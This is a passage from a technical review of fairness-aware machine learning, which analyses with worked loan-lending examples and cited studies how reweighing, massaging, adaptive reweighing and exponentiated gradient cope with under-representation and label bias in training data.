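Reweighting, a pre-processing method, counts each recorded positive in B several times so that B's weighted ratio of positives to negatives matches A's. In the loan example with nu = 0.5, B has 100 recorded repayers and 300 recorded defaulters, while A has equal numbers of each, so each recorded repayer in B counts three times. Among the people in B whom the best rule approves, the 80 recorded repayers now have a weight of 240 against 120 recorded defaulters, so the learner approves the whole group. Among those whom the best rule rejects, the 20 recorded repayers have a weight of 60 against 180, so the learner still rejects the other group.

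When the data has a single bias, reweighting doesn't require either inequality to hold, so it works even when group A is too small to help. But it uses A's base rate as the target, and matching that rate doesn't guarantee that the data is sound.

Blum and Stangl show this with a case in which both biases act at once. Outcomes are perfectly predictable (eta = 0), a quarter of each group is truly positive, beta_neg = 1/3 and nu = 1/2, and none of B's positives are missing. If B has 240 members, 60 are repayers and 180 are defaulters. Two thirds of the defaulters go missing, which leaves 60. Half of the repayers are then recorded as defaulters. This leaves 30 recorded repayers and 90 recorded defaulters, so B's recorded base rate is 25%, the same as its true base rate and A's.

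Reweighting therefore changes nothing. But of the 60 people whom the learner should approve, 30 have a positive label and 30 a negative one, so approving them all and rejecting them all give the same training error. With slightly more label bias, the learner rejects the whole group. At nu = 0.6, only 24 of the 60 still have a positive label. Reweighting counts each of them one and a third times, which gives them a total weight of 32, still less than the 36 for the mislabelled repayers. Equal opportunity recovers the best rules in this case unless B makes up more than five sixths of the population.

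### Does demographic parity fail too?

Blum and Stangl left demographic parity out of their table because they concluded that it could not recover from either bias. In their example of under-representation, outcomes are perfectly predictable and half of each group is positive, but half of B's positives are missing from the biased data. On that data, a perfect classifier approves half of A but only a third of the remaining members of B, so it violates demographic parity.

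They say only that demographic parity has similar limitations under label bias, but this appears to be wrong. Label flips leave approval rates unchanged, so the best rules still satisfy demographic parity on the biased data.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a theorem for demographic parity that supports this. When nobody is missing, its conditions reduce to

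1 − 2 × eta > 2 × r × nu × (1 − eta)

The conditions for equal opportunity reduce to the same inequality, so under label bias alone, the two constraints recover the best rules in the same cases.

Their theorem is also stated for under-representation, but the proof for that case assumes that a classifier's approval rate is the same on the biased data as on the true data, which is false when beta_pos and beta_neg differ. Blum and Stangl's example meets all of the theorem's conditions, yet demographic parity fails in it.

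Demographic parity should have its own row in the table, with "fails" for under-representation and "recovers" for label bias. Equalized odds has the opposite pattern. A developer who knows that only one of these biases is present could use whichever of the two criteria recovers from it, but of the three, only equal opportunity works for both.

### When applicants are not all alike

Blum and Stangl's model has only two types of people. With eta = 0.2, everyone has either an 80% or a 20% chance of repaying. Sharma and Deshpande's method of proof shows how much depends on this assumption.

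They start from the probability that a member of B with given features appears as a positive in the biased data. If the true probability is q, the apparent one is

(1 − nu) × beta_pos × q / (beta_pos × q + beta_neg × (1 − q))

This increases with q, so the bias changes only where the cut-off falls, not the order in which a learner would rank members of B. The most accurate classifier under equal opportunity is therefore always a pair of cut-offs on the true probability, one for each group, even when the learner has only biased data.

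If everyone's chance is either 20% or 80%, any cut-off between those values produces the same decisions, so the constraint only has to bring both groups' cut-offs back into that range, even if it doesn't restore the correct cut-off of 50%. Real applicants' chances vary continuously, so even a slightly wrong cut-off gives some people the wrong decision. This fits Liao and Naghizadeh's finding that enforcing equal true positive rates on mislabelled data leaves the cut-offs too high in both groups.

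Sharma and Deshpande relax the assumption by letting the chance of an error vary from person to person, up to a maximum below one half, as long as base rates stay equal. The same two inequalities then guarantee recovery, with the maximum in place of eta. They also prove that the inequalities are necessary when the chance of an error is the same for everyone. Both settings still require that nobody's chance of being positive is close to 50%.

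For arbitrary data, letting the classifier abstain creates a gap. A classifier penalized 0.2 for each abstention and 1 for each error does best by abstaining on everyone whose chance is between 20% and 80%. If its remaining decisions satisfy equal opportunity and the two inequalities hold with 0.2 in place of eta, an equal opportunity classifier trained on the biased data makes the same decisions for everyone on whom the first doesn't abstain. The theorem doesn't cover the rest, who are the applicants a lender most needs help with.

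Sharma and Deshpande also prove a version for learners restricted to a limited family of classifiers, such as linear ones. The best classifier in the family must be fair and must remain the best when the probabilities change slightly. The theorem allows more bias if the classifier remains the best under larger changes. In their illustration the tolerance is 5%, so beta_pos must be within 5% of beta_neg. Most of the disadvantaged group may be missing from the data, but positives and negatives must be missing at almost the same rate. With r = 0.2 and nobody missing, this tolerance allows nu to be as high as 0.25. Both limits are much tighter than those in Blum and Stangl's setting.

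### Which changes in the data a constraint absorbs

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) fixed a fairness constraint and studied which biases it can overcome, rather than fixing a bias and comparing constraints. In their setting, the training data contains the wrong proportions of each group, but the people within each combination of group and label are representative. This setting includes under-representation but excludes label bias.

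For equalized odds, the difference between the training data and the true population can be split into two parts. The constraint cancels one part, however large it is, but has no effect on the other. It can therefore undo the bias only if the other part is too small to change which classifier is best.

The constraint cancels changes in the mix of groups within each label, provided that the overall share of positive labels stays the same. In the loan example, half of all applicants would repay. Removing half of B regardless of label leaves 400 repayers and 400 defaulters, so the share is still one half and equalized odds can cancel the whole change. Removing only half of B's repayers leaves 400 repayers and 500 defaulters, which lowers the share to 44%. Recovery then depends on whether the best classifier remains the best despite the part of the change that the constraint doesn't cancel.

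Even this requires the best classifier to satisfy equalized odds on the true population, but that condition is not sufficient. Maity and colleagues construct a case in which the best classifier is perfectly fair, but enforcing fairness on the biased data gives a worse result than training without the constraint.

They also examined a constraint requiring equal error rates in the two groups. Suppose an ordinary model has an error rate of 10% in A and 30% in B, and a constrained one has 15% in both. The constrained model makes fewer errors overall only if A makes up less than 75% of the people the lender will use it on. If B really is a small group and is only slightly under-represented in the training data, the constraint lowers overall accuracy.

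To test the theory on real data, Maity and colleagues divided the COMPAS defendants into four groups by sex and race. They trained one logistic regression with a strict equalized odds constraint and another with a loose one, and repeated this on 100 random splits. To represent the unbiased population, they resampled the test data to make the four groups equal in size while keeping the share of each label unchanged. On this balanced data, the strict model's accuracy was 0.652, against 0.634 for the loose one. On test data with the original proportions, the strict model was slightly less accurate, at 0.660 against 0.668. The gain on balanced data is modest, and the experiment changes only the group proportions, which is the kind of shift the constraint should correct for.

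### Can the data reveal which bias it has?

Choosing the right constraint requires knowing which bias is present. Favier and colleagues studied whether biased data contains any evidence of which bias produced it. They start from an imagined fair world with equal base rates, apply a bias to it, and derive what the resulting data must look like.

Label bias leaves detectable patterns in the data. Consider an invented dataset of 63 men and 37 women. All 21 men with a doctorate have the favourable label, and none of the 10 men with only a bachelor's degree do. If a random process had flipped some of the men's labels in either direction, there would be exceptions in these two categories, so the men's labels must be correct. Their base rate is 45/63, or 71%. Of the women, 10 have the favourable label, including 6 of the 9 with a doctorate. Even if all 9 were truly positive, random flipping would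 have removed the label from only a third of the truly positive women, so at most 15 of the 37 women, or 41%, were truly positive. Label bias alone therefore cannot have produced this data from equal base rates.

The argument treats the proportions in a small table as exact, and Favier and colleagues acknowledge that using such tests in practice would require nearly perfect knowledge of the probabilities. Under-representation is even harder to test for, because any base rates in a dataset could have come from equal ones through some pair of removal rates. A developer who finds fewer positives in B therefore can't tell from the data alone whether positives are missing from B or the groups really differ. Blum and Stangl's guarantee depends on which is true.

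Favier and colleagues also prove that enforcing demographic parity on data with missing positives overshoots, and they use this to explain an earlier result by Wick and colleagues. Most fairness methods in that experiment did badly when people were missing from the data, but the one that measured approval rates on a separate, unbiased sample without labels performed steadily. A lender with a representative list of applicants could do the same without knowing who would repay, because demographic parity doesn't require labels.

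Favier and colleagues tested several methods on simulated data with equal base rates. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier against a second model that predicts the person's group, performed best under label bias. It performed poorly under selection bias, as the theory predicts.

All of these results assume that the bias does not depend on a person's features. Favier and colleagues later called this assumption unrealistic. For example, employers may reject an applicant with a foreign-sounding name more often than a compatriot with a more common name. Without the assumption, even the first step of Blum and Stangl's proof can fail. If labellers mostly mislabel B's borderline repayers, the remaining recorded repayers are those the best rule is most likely to approve. The rule's measured true positive rate in B is then too high, so it violates equal opportunity on the biased data.

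Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, consider a harsher setting, in which an adversary may corrupt the training data and the corruption need not follow fixed rates. The title of their related paper, *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data*, suggests that the prospects are much worse there.

### How much data does recovery take?

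The theorem assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested it with limited data in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. They generated artificial people with three features each, gave each group its own linear best rule, and removed positive examples from group B. They then trained a seven-parameter logistic regression with and without an in-processing equalized odds constraint, and measured how often its predictions on untouched test data matched the best classifier's.

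The simulations use r = 0.2 and eta = 0.4, and each was run 50 times. The paper restates Blum and Stangl's condition without one of its terms, which makes the condition look easier to meet. But the simulation settings also satisfy the original condition at every level of bias, so with unlimited data the agreement should be 1.

| Training examples | Average agreement with the constraint |
|---|---|
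| 300 | 0.837 |
| 3,000 | 0.942 |
| 30,000 | 0.982 |

These are averages over all levels of bias, and results for the minority were worse in the smallest samples. With 300 examples and 90% of B's positives missing, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on about 64% of the minority.

With 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model did better than the constrained one when 20% or fewer of B's positives were missing. With eta = 0.4, an unconstrained learner with enough data would still choose the best rules until a third of the positives were missing. Below that level, the constraint has nothing to correct, and satisfying it on a small sample only adds noise. With 30,000 examples, the constrained model did better at almost every level of bias.

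Akpinar and colleagues conclude that many practical datasets are too small, or too mildly biased, for the constraint to help. However, the 30,000 examples needed to fit seven parameters is not a general figure. With eta = 0.4, even the best classifier is right only 60% of the time, and such noisy labels make any rule hard to learn. The number of examples needed would probably be lower for more predictable outcomes, and it would be higher for more complex models.

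### When the assumptions fail

Unequal base rates did far more harm than small samples. Akpinar and colleagues define a group's base rate as the share of its members that the best classifier approves. They removed 40% of the positive examples from group B, the minority, trained on 30,000 examples, and varied group A's base rate while keeping B's at 0.5. When A's base rate was also 0.5, the constrained model recovered the best classifier. When it was 0.8, the model's agreement with the best classifier in group B fell to 0.423, which is worse than random guessing.

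The groups' actual labels differed much less than those figures suggest. Because 40% of the labels were the opposite of the best rule's prediction, the share of truly positive people was 50% in B and only 56% in A. But the best rule's true positive rate was 60% in B and about 86% in A, so it violated equalized odds even on unbiased data. A strictly constrained learner would therefore not choose it, no matter how much data it had.

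A fairness constraint restores the best classifier only if that classifier was fair to begin with, and under-representation hides the evidence about whether it was. This is the most serious practical objection to using a constraint to undo bias. A developer may still want equal true positive rates for their own sake, but can't assume that enforcing them makes the classifier more accurate.

When the researchers removed members of B regardless of label, agreement in the minority stayed above 90% for smaller removals but fell to 69.4% when 99% of the group was missing. That left only about 60 of the 6,000 minority examples, and a single model fitted to both groups mostly followed the majority. These results are consistent with Ceccon and colleagues' finding that ordinary models withstand the loss of 80% of a group.

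To study label bias, Akpinar and colleagues set 40% of group A's labels opposite to the best classifier's prediction and varied this share in group B from 0 to 45%. The further B's share was from 40%, the less the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on the minority group. This happened even when B's labels were cleaner than A's, because any difference in noise gives the best classifier different error rates in the two groups. The result agrees with Blum and Stangl's conclusion that equalized odds cannot recover from label bias. The experiment doesn't test their more hopeful conclusion about equal opportunity, because it enforced only equalized odds and used a different model of label bias.

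### In-processing or post-processing?

Blum and Stangl's theorem applies to a learner that satisfies the constraint during training. Akpinar and colleagues repeated their experiments with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method for equalized odds. When the theorem's assumptions held, the results were very similar. With 30,000 examples, post-processing also recovered the best classifier in most cases.

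The method sometimes could not run on small samples, because it needs the original model to make both positive and negative predictions in each group, and a model trained on heavily biased data may reject everyone in B. With 300 examples, this happened in 5 of the 50 runs when 90% of B's positives were missing, and in 8 when 95% were.

When the assumptions failed because base rates were unequal, in-processing agreed with the best classifier more often than post-processing did, especially in the minority. It also did so when the researchers damaged the features instead of the labels, by setting one of the three features to zero for some members of B. In-processing's agreement stayed above 0.95 for most amounts of damage, while post-processing's fell steadily in one of the groups.

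Akpinar and colleagues attribute the difference to how strictly each method enforces the constraint. Their in-processing method gave equal weight to accuracy and fairness, so it could allow a small violation of equalized odds to avoid many errors. The post-processing method had to satisfy the criterion exactly on the biased data, even where the best classifier did not satisfy it. If this explanation is right, the advantage comes more from the looser constraint than from the stage at which the method acts, and a post-processing method that allowed small violations might do as well.

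## How do pre-processing methods respond to biased data?

Reweighing is the best-known pre-processing method. Fairness toolkits provide the version that Kamiran and Calders (2012) describe in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. It moves both groups to the base rate of the whole dataset, which the bias may already have lowered, whereas Blum and Stangl's version matches group B's base rate to group A's.

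### Reweighing

If group and label were independent, the share of people with group s and label y would be P(S = s) × P(Y = y). Reweighing gives each person with that combination the weight

W(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y)

with all three probabilities taken from the recorded data. Combinations that are rarer than independence would predict get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

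In the loan example with beta_pos = 0.5, the training data has 900 people, of whom 300 belong to B and 400 are repayers. If repayment were independent of group, B would have about 133 repayers (300 × 400 / 900). It has only 100, so each of those repayers gets a weight of 1.33.

| Group and recorded label | People, beta_pos = 0.5 | Weight | Weighted total | People, nu = 0.5 | Weight | Weighted total |
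|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 300 | 0.89 | 267 | 300 | 0.80 | 240 |
| A, defaulted | 300 | 1.11 | 333 | 300 | 1.20 | 360 |
| B, repaid | 100 | 1.33 | 133 | 100 | 1.60 | 160 |
| B, defaulted | 200 | 0.83 | 167 | 300 | 0.80 | 240 |

After reweighing, both groups are 44% positive when repayers are missing from the data and 40% positive when labels are wrong, although the true base rate is 50%. Kamiran and Calders deliberately keep the overall share of positives unchanged, because banks can grant only a limited number of loans and universities have a limited number of places. When bias has lowered that share, reweighing spreads the shortfall across both groups instead of correcting it.

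The weights can still keep the learner from rejecting everyone in B. Suppose nu = 0.5 and outcomes are perfectly predictable. Of B's 200 real repayers, 100 have correct labels, with a total weight of 160, and 100 have wrong labels, with a total weight of 80, so the learner approves all 200. If 20% of outcomes differ from what the best rule predicts, the people in B whom that rule approves include 80 recorded repayers, with a total weight of 128, and 120 recorded defaulters, with a total weight of 96, so the learner still approves them.

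Real applicants' chances of repaying vary continuously, so the exact approval threshold matters too. The next table shows the lowest chance of repaying at which an applicant is approved, assuming the learner can tell the groups apart.

| Training data | A, unweighted | A, reweighed | B, unweighted | B, reweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta_pos = 0.5 | 50% | 56% | 67% | 56% |
| nu = 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 100% | 67% |
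| No bias, but B's true base rate is 25% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 33% |

When repayers are missing, reweighing gives both groups the same threshold, but it is slightly too high. In this example it stays below 62.5% however many of B's repayers are missing. Label bias is harder to correct. Reweighing lowers B's threshold from 100% to 67%, which is still above A's, and B's threshold passes 80% once nu exceeds about 0.7. Blum and Stangl's version of reweighing would restore B's threshold to exactly 50% in both biased cases and leave A's unchanged.

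Reweighing uses only the four counts of examples by group and label. If half of group B is missing regardless of label, both groups still have a recorded base rate of 50%, so every weight is 1. A group's total weight always equals its head count, so reweighing never compensates for a group being small. The weights are also all 1 when two biases leave the recorded base rates equal, as in Blum and Stangl's counterexample.

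### When the groups really differ

The last row of the threshold table shows the main danger. If B's 300 recorded defaulters actually defaulted, the counts, and therefore the weights, are the same as with nu = 0.5. But because reweighing has now imposed an equality between the groups that never existed, the lender approves members of B with a 33% chance of repaying and rejects members of A with a 59% chance.

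Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, using simulated medical data with accurate labels. Each dataset had 10,000 people in two groups. The event to be predicted, such as an illness, affected 10% of the first group and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of the second. The second group made up either a fifth or half of the population. The researchers compared models trained with and without the weights over 3,000 repetitions.

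The harm was greatest when the group with more illness was also the minority. Its false negative rate, the share of ill people whom the model missed, rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in false negative rates between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have judged the method a success. The pattern was the same for six kinds of classifier.

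Whether the weights help or harm can therefore depend on a fact missing from the data. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If a minority has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighing causes more missed cases. But if its members are rarely screened, the recorded rate is too low, and reweighing may correct part of the error.

### Changing the labels instead

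Kamiran and Calders also describe massaging, which changes labels. It trains a model to score everyone, then relabels the highest-scoring recorded negatives in B as positive and the lowest-scoring recorded positives in A as negative, in equal numbers, until the base rates match.

With label bias at nu = 0.5, massaging changes 60 labels in each group of the loan data. Label bias doesn't alter the order in which a learner ranks members of B, so with good scores, most of the 60 people promoted in B would be repayers who had been mislabelled, and their new labels would be correct. But all 60 people demoted in A repaid, so their new labels are wrong. With beta_pos = 0.5, massaging changes 34 labels in each group, and all 68 new labels are wrong because the records that remain in the data were already labelled correctly.

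In Kamiran and Calders' experiments, massaging reduced the gap in approval rates more than reweighing did, with little loss of accuracy. However, they measured accuracy against the recorded labels, and they concede that insisting on this kind of accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced the labels.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sharma and colleagues found reweighing to be among the most stable methods in their experiment and offered two theorems to explain why. The theorems cover the case in which one subgroup, either B's positives or B's negatives, stays in the data with probability beta. Let alpha be the size of the smallest of the four combinations of group and label divided by the size of the largest, measured before any bias. Let L(f) be classifier f's average loss on the true distribution and L'(f) its reweighed loss on the biased one. Theorem 1 states that

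(alpha² / 4) × L(f) ≤ L'(f) ≤ (4 / alpha) × L(f)

for every classifier f, whatever the value of beta. The reweighed loss therefore can't drift arbitrarily far from the true loss, even if almost the whole subgroup is missing.

Theorem 2 concerns the classifier g that minimizes the reweighed loss on N biased examples. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and f* is the Bayes optimal classifier, then with probability at least 1 − delta,

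L(g) ≤ (16 / (alpha³ × beta)) × √(ln(2/delta) / (2N)) + (16 / alpha³) × L(f*)

These constants are very large for real data. In Adult, the smallest subgroup is high-income women and the largest is low-income men, so alpha is about 0.078 and the factor 16 / alpha³ is about 34,000. Since no loss can exceed 1, the theorem's guarantee is informative for Adult only if the best possible classifier has a loss below 1 in 34,000. Ordinary logistic regression misclassifies about 14% of cases in Adult. Bringing the first term down to 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 200 billion training examples, even if nobody were missing from the data. If all four subgroups were the same size, the factor would still be 16, and the guarantee would be uninformative unless the best loss was below 6.25%.

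The second theorem also has no term for how flexible the classifier is. Such guarantees normally need one, because a classifier that memorizes its training data can classify that data perfectly and still make many errors on new people.

The proof of Theorem 1 explains the stability by showing that the reweighed loss weights each subgroup's average loss by exactly the product of its group's share and its label's share of the biased data. Losing people at random doesn't change the average within a subgroup, so beta affects the reweighed loss only through those shares, which change slowly. This is why the threshold in the loan example never exceeds 62.5%, while without weights it would approach 100% as B's repayers disappeared from the data.

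The argument doesn't extend to label bias. Once some repayers are labeled as defaulters, B's recorded defaulters are no longer a representative sample of its real defaulters, and the average loss within that subgroup changes too.

### Adaptive reweighing

Reweighing balances the training data without checking the resulting classifier's predictions, which may still be unequal across groups. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, adjust the weights until the predictions satisfy a chosen fairness criterion.

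The method assumes that true labels exist and satisfy the fairness criterion. It also assumes that whoever recorded the labels tried to be accurate but had a fixed degree of bias, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as that bias allows. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It follows that the true and recorded label probabilities differ by an exponential factor. In the algorithm, the odds that any member of B has a truly favourable label are the recorded odds multiplied by e^lambda, where lambda is unknown.

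If lambda were known, weighting the training data could undo the bias. Each recorded positive in B would get the weight e^lambda / (1 + e^lambda), each recorded negative in B would get 1 / (1 + e^lambda), and everyone in A would get one half. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted data is then equivalent to training on the true labels for a somewhat different mix of people.

To find lambda, they use a loop:

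1. Set lambda to 0 and train a classifier.
2. Measure how far its predictions violate the criterion. For demographic parity, this is B's approval rate minus the overall rate.
3. Subtract the violation, multiplied by a step size, from lambda.
4. Recompute the weights, retrain, and return to step 2.

They used a step size of 1 and 100 rounds in all their experiments.

In the loan example with nu = 0.5, the first classifier rejects all of B and approves half of A, so the overall approval rate is 30% and the violation is −0.3. Lambda rises to 0.3, which makes a recorded repayer in B count 1.35 times as much as a recorded defaulter. The people in B whom the best rule approves include 80 recorded repayers and 120 recorded defaulters. With the new weights, the 80 repayers count as much as 108 defaulters, still fewer than 120, so the learner rejects the group again. The next update raises lambda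 to 0.6 and the ratio to 1.82. The repayers now outweigh the defaulters, so the learner approves half of B and the violation disappears.

The loop works here because label bias leaves approval rates unchanged. With beta_pos = 0.5 instead, the first classifier is already the best one, but the loop would keep raising the weights of B's remaining members because the classifier approves only 40% of them.

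The assumed link between true and recorded labels surprisingly fits under-representation better than label bias. Under-representation multiplies everyone's odds in B by beta_pos / beta_neg, as the assumption requires, whereas label bias changes the odds by a factor that depends on the person's true chance of repaying. With nu = 0.5, someone with an 80% chance of repaying has recorded odds one sixth of the true odds, while for someone with a 20% chance the fraction is four ninths. No single lambda can correct both. A ratio of 3 would put the approval threshold back at 50%, but the estimated probabilities would be 67% and 25% instead of 80% and 20%. These errors wouldn't hurt a lender who only approves or rejects, but they would hurt one who sets interest rates by risk.

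Measuring violations of equal opportunity and equalized odds requires the true labels, but Jiang and Nachum use the recorded ones. Under the bias model used here, this is harmless for equal opportunity but not for equalized odds, because mislabelled repayers inflate B's measured false positive rate. The loop then gives more weight to B's recorded defaulters, who include those repayers. Sharma and colleagues ran the method with equalized odds, so their label-bias results come from the less favourable setting.

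The strongest evidence for recovery is a test on MNIST, a dataset of images of handwritten digits. Jiang and Nachum picked 20% of the training images at random and relabelled them as the digit 2. They then required classifiers to predict a 2 for 10% of images, the true rate.

| Training method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Post-processing | 89.79% |
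| In-processing | 94.05% |
| Adaptive reweighing | 96.16% |
| True labels | 97.85% |

Adaptive reweighing removed most of the damage, but the researchers had supplied the correct rate, which a lender with biased records doesn't have. The test also involved no groups of people. On the usual fairness datasets, they scored the method against recorded labels, which can't show whether it recovered the true ones. On the Communities and Crime data, enforcing demographic parity cut the violation from 0.42 to 0.01 and raised the error rate from 12% to 30%. Part of that rise is disagreement with bad labels if the assumption about the labels holds, but if it doesn't, the method has made a good classifier much less accurate.

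Jiang and Nachum also prove that the learned classifier approaches the true label function as the data grows, if lambda is right. But the guaranteed rate is slow. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data, unless the data varies in fewer than ten dimensions.

Sharma and colleagues classify adaptive reweighing as pre-processing because it changes only the weights of the training examples. That is debatable, since the method retrains the model up to 100 times and adjusts the weights to the model's predictions. A firm that wants to publish a corrected dataset can compute ordinary weights once, but adaptive weights are tailored to the model used to compute them.

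### Searching for better weights

Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, used a genetic algorithm instead of a formula to find one weight for each combination of group and label. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best sets of weights so far. Each search trained and scored models using 1,000 sets of weights. Across 11 datasets, the evolved weights gave better trade-offs between fairness and predictive performance than Kamiran and Calders' weights, which did not differ significantly from using no weights.

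This doesn't contradict the evidence that reweighing is stable under injected bias, because a method can be stable without improving much on the baseline. It also doesn't show that evolved weights would cope with biased data, because Saini and colleagues injected no bias and the search scores candidates against the recorded labels. If nu is high, the search will favour weights that reproduce the wrong labels.

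Weights can also be set for individuals instead of subgroups. *LiLAW* (2025), a method for training on noisy labels, weights each example by how confident the model is and how far its prediction is from the label. It improved fairness on the Adult dataset, even though the weights did not take group membership into account. In principle, individual weights could pick out the mislabelled repayers, which no subgroup weight can do. But this depends on the model being right more often than the labels. In the loan example with nu = 0.5, an ordinary learner that can identify members of group B rejects them all, so the 80 correctly labelled repayers are the ones who look mislabelled.

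### Changing the features

Some pre-processing methods change the features rather than the labels or weights, so that a model can no longer infer which group a person belongs to. The simplest version deletes the protected attribute, although proxies for it may remain. When Kamiran and Calders removed sex from census income data, a decision tree's gap in approval rates went from 16.5 to 16.7 percentage points. On Dutch census data, the gap fell from 34.9 to 17.9. Deleting the most strongly correlated features as well narrowed the gap further but usually reduced accuracy more than reweighing or massaging did.

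Correlation removal transforms the features so that they no longer correlate with the protected attribute. If this hid the group completely and lost no information about repayment, the learner would have to use one threshold for everybody. In the loan example, that threshold would be 56% with beta_pos = 0.5 and 62.5% with nu = 0.5, which is about as good as reweighing. Neither condition is likely to hold in practice, because features can be uncorrelated with the group and still reveal it in combination, and the transformation may remove something that predicts repayment.

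Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) argue in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* that fair predictions don't require making the features fully independent of the protected attribute. They prove that a prediction computed from the features can't depend on that attribute more strongly than the features do. Making the features independent of it therefore guarantees demographic parity, but also removes differences that would never have affected the prediction. Their method transforms the data only as far as the prediction requires, which preserves more accuracy. But they measure accuracy against the recorded outcomes, so if those are biased, some of the preserved accuracy could come from reproducing the bias.

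### Progress that appears only on biased test data

Akpinar and colleagues tested correlation removal on simulated training data in which they had under-sampled one group, then measured accuracy on both biased and unbiased data. On the biased data, the method appeared to improve the model more as the bias grew, but accuracy on the unbiased data did not improve significantly. A developer who had only the biased data would therefore have overestimated the method's benefit.

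Biased records could also make a useful method look bad. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated loan applications in which the decision process raised one group's qualification scores and lowered the other's by up to 60%. They combined four levels of this prejudice with four levels of under-representation, giving 16 scenarios. When models were trained on each dataset in a single batch, standard reweighing never ranked in the top two of five approaches for predictive performance, and it ranked second for fairness in nine scenarios. An in-processing demographic parity constraint ranked first for fairness in all 16. However, the models had to predict approvals that already included the prejudice, so some of reweighing's poor predictive performance may reflect predictions that differed from unfair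 decisions.

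## How do in-processing methods respond to biased data?

In-processing methods train on the recorded labels, and some also use those labels to measure unfairness, so wrong labels can distort both the training and the measurement. Sharma and colleagues tested exponentiated gradient, grid search, the prejudice remover and GerryFair. These methods differ mainly in which gap between groups they are designed to reduce, and each bias distorts only some of those gaps.

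### Putting a price on unfairness

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced both exponentiated gradient and grid search. Both methods look for the classifier that makes the fewest errors while keeping its fairness gaps within a tolerance. Each gap is the difference between one group's rate and the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of reference cards for fairness methods, notes that the two groups can therefore differ by up to twice the tolerance.

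Ordinary training software can't enforce such limits, so the method replaces each limit with a price. The result is a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

error + sum over all limits of price × (gap − tolerance)

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game. A learner picks classifiers to make the quantity small, and an opponent picks prices to make it large, subject to a cap on their total. Exponentiated gradient plays the game in rounds:

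1. Start with equal prices on all limits. The prices for "too high" and "too low" cancel out, so the first classifier is an ordinary one.
2. Train the classifier that costs least at the current prices.
3. Measure its gaps on the training data. Raise the prices of the limits it breaks, by a factor that grows exponentially with the violation.
4. Repeat until neither side could gain much by departing from its average choice so far.

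The method returns the classifiers from every round. For each applicant, it picks one at random and uses that classifier's decision.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this mixture is nearly as accurate as the most accurate classifier within the fairness limits. The guarantee applies to the distribution that produced the training data, so when that data is biased, it does not extend to the unbiased distribution.

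### Each round reweights and relabels

Step 2 is a cost-sensitive training problem, in which each person has one penalty for approval and another for rejection. A wrong decision adds 1 to the penalty, and an adjustment for each group raises or lowers the penalty for approving its members. An ordinary learner can solve the problem if each person's training label is the decision with the lower penalty and their weight is the difference between the two penalties.

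On the loan data with nu = 0.5 and a demographic parity limit, the first classifier rejects all of B, so the method starts to reward approving members of B and penalize approving members of A. If the reward for each approval in B has reached 0.3, the penalty for each approval in A is 0.2, because A is one and a half times as large.

| Group and recorded label | Cost of rejecting | Cost of approving | Weight | Training label |
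|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Repaid |
| A, defaulted | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Defaulted |
| B, repaid | 1 | −0.3 | 1.3 | Repaid |
| B, defaulted | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Defaulted |

Good applicants are the people whom the best rule approves, and they have an 80% chance of repaying. The rest are poor applicants, with a 20% chance. B's good applicants include 80 recorded repayers, who now have a total weight of 104, and 120 recorded defaulters, who have a total weight of 84. The learner therefore approves B's good applicants, and any discount between 0.2 and 0.8 would have the same effect. A discount above 1 would give approval a lower loss than rejection even for B's recorded defaulters, so the method would relabel them as repayers.

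Demographic parity does less well when repayers are missing. Like adaptive reweighing, it keeps correcting a classifier that was already the best. With beta_pos = 0.5, the discount rises to 0.78, and approving B's poor applicants then carries no penalty for the learner. The final mixture approves everyone in B one time in six. On the true population, this adds about 33 loans in B, about 27 of them to defaulters.

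### Equalized odds with wrong labels

With nu = 0.5, the best rules appear to have a false positive rate of 40% in group B, twice the real rate. The effect of equalized odds here depends on whether the model can distinguish the groups.

If the model can't tell the groups apart, an ordinary learner pools them, and A's correct records outweigh B's wrong ones, so it makes the best decisions for both. Exponentiated gradient finds a 20-point gap in false positive rates and raises the penalty for approving B's recorded defaulters. But this model can't reject B's good applicants without also rejecting A's. The measured gap is always 0.2 times the difference between the shares of good and poor applicants it approves, so the gap closes only if the model stops distinguishing between them. Rejecting everybody does this with the least error on the recorded data. Even if equalized odds is relaxed to allow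 a 2-point gap, the mixture can approve only a tenth of the good applicants in each group, although the ordinary learner treated both groups correctly.

A model that can tell the groups apart keeps the best rule for B but makes worse decisions about A. It rejects 20 of A's 300 good applicants and approves 80 of the 300 poor ones, which raises A's false positive rate to 40% and lowers its true accuracy from 80% to 70%. The recorded rates are now equal, but A's defaulters actually get loans twice as often as B's. By the end, the fairness penalties have reduced the weight of every record in A to zero, and each recorded repayer in B counts twice as much as a recorded defaulter.

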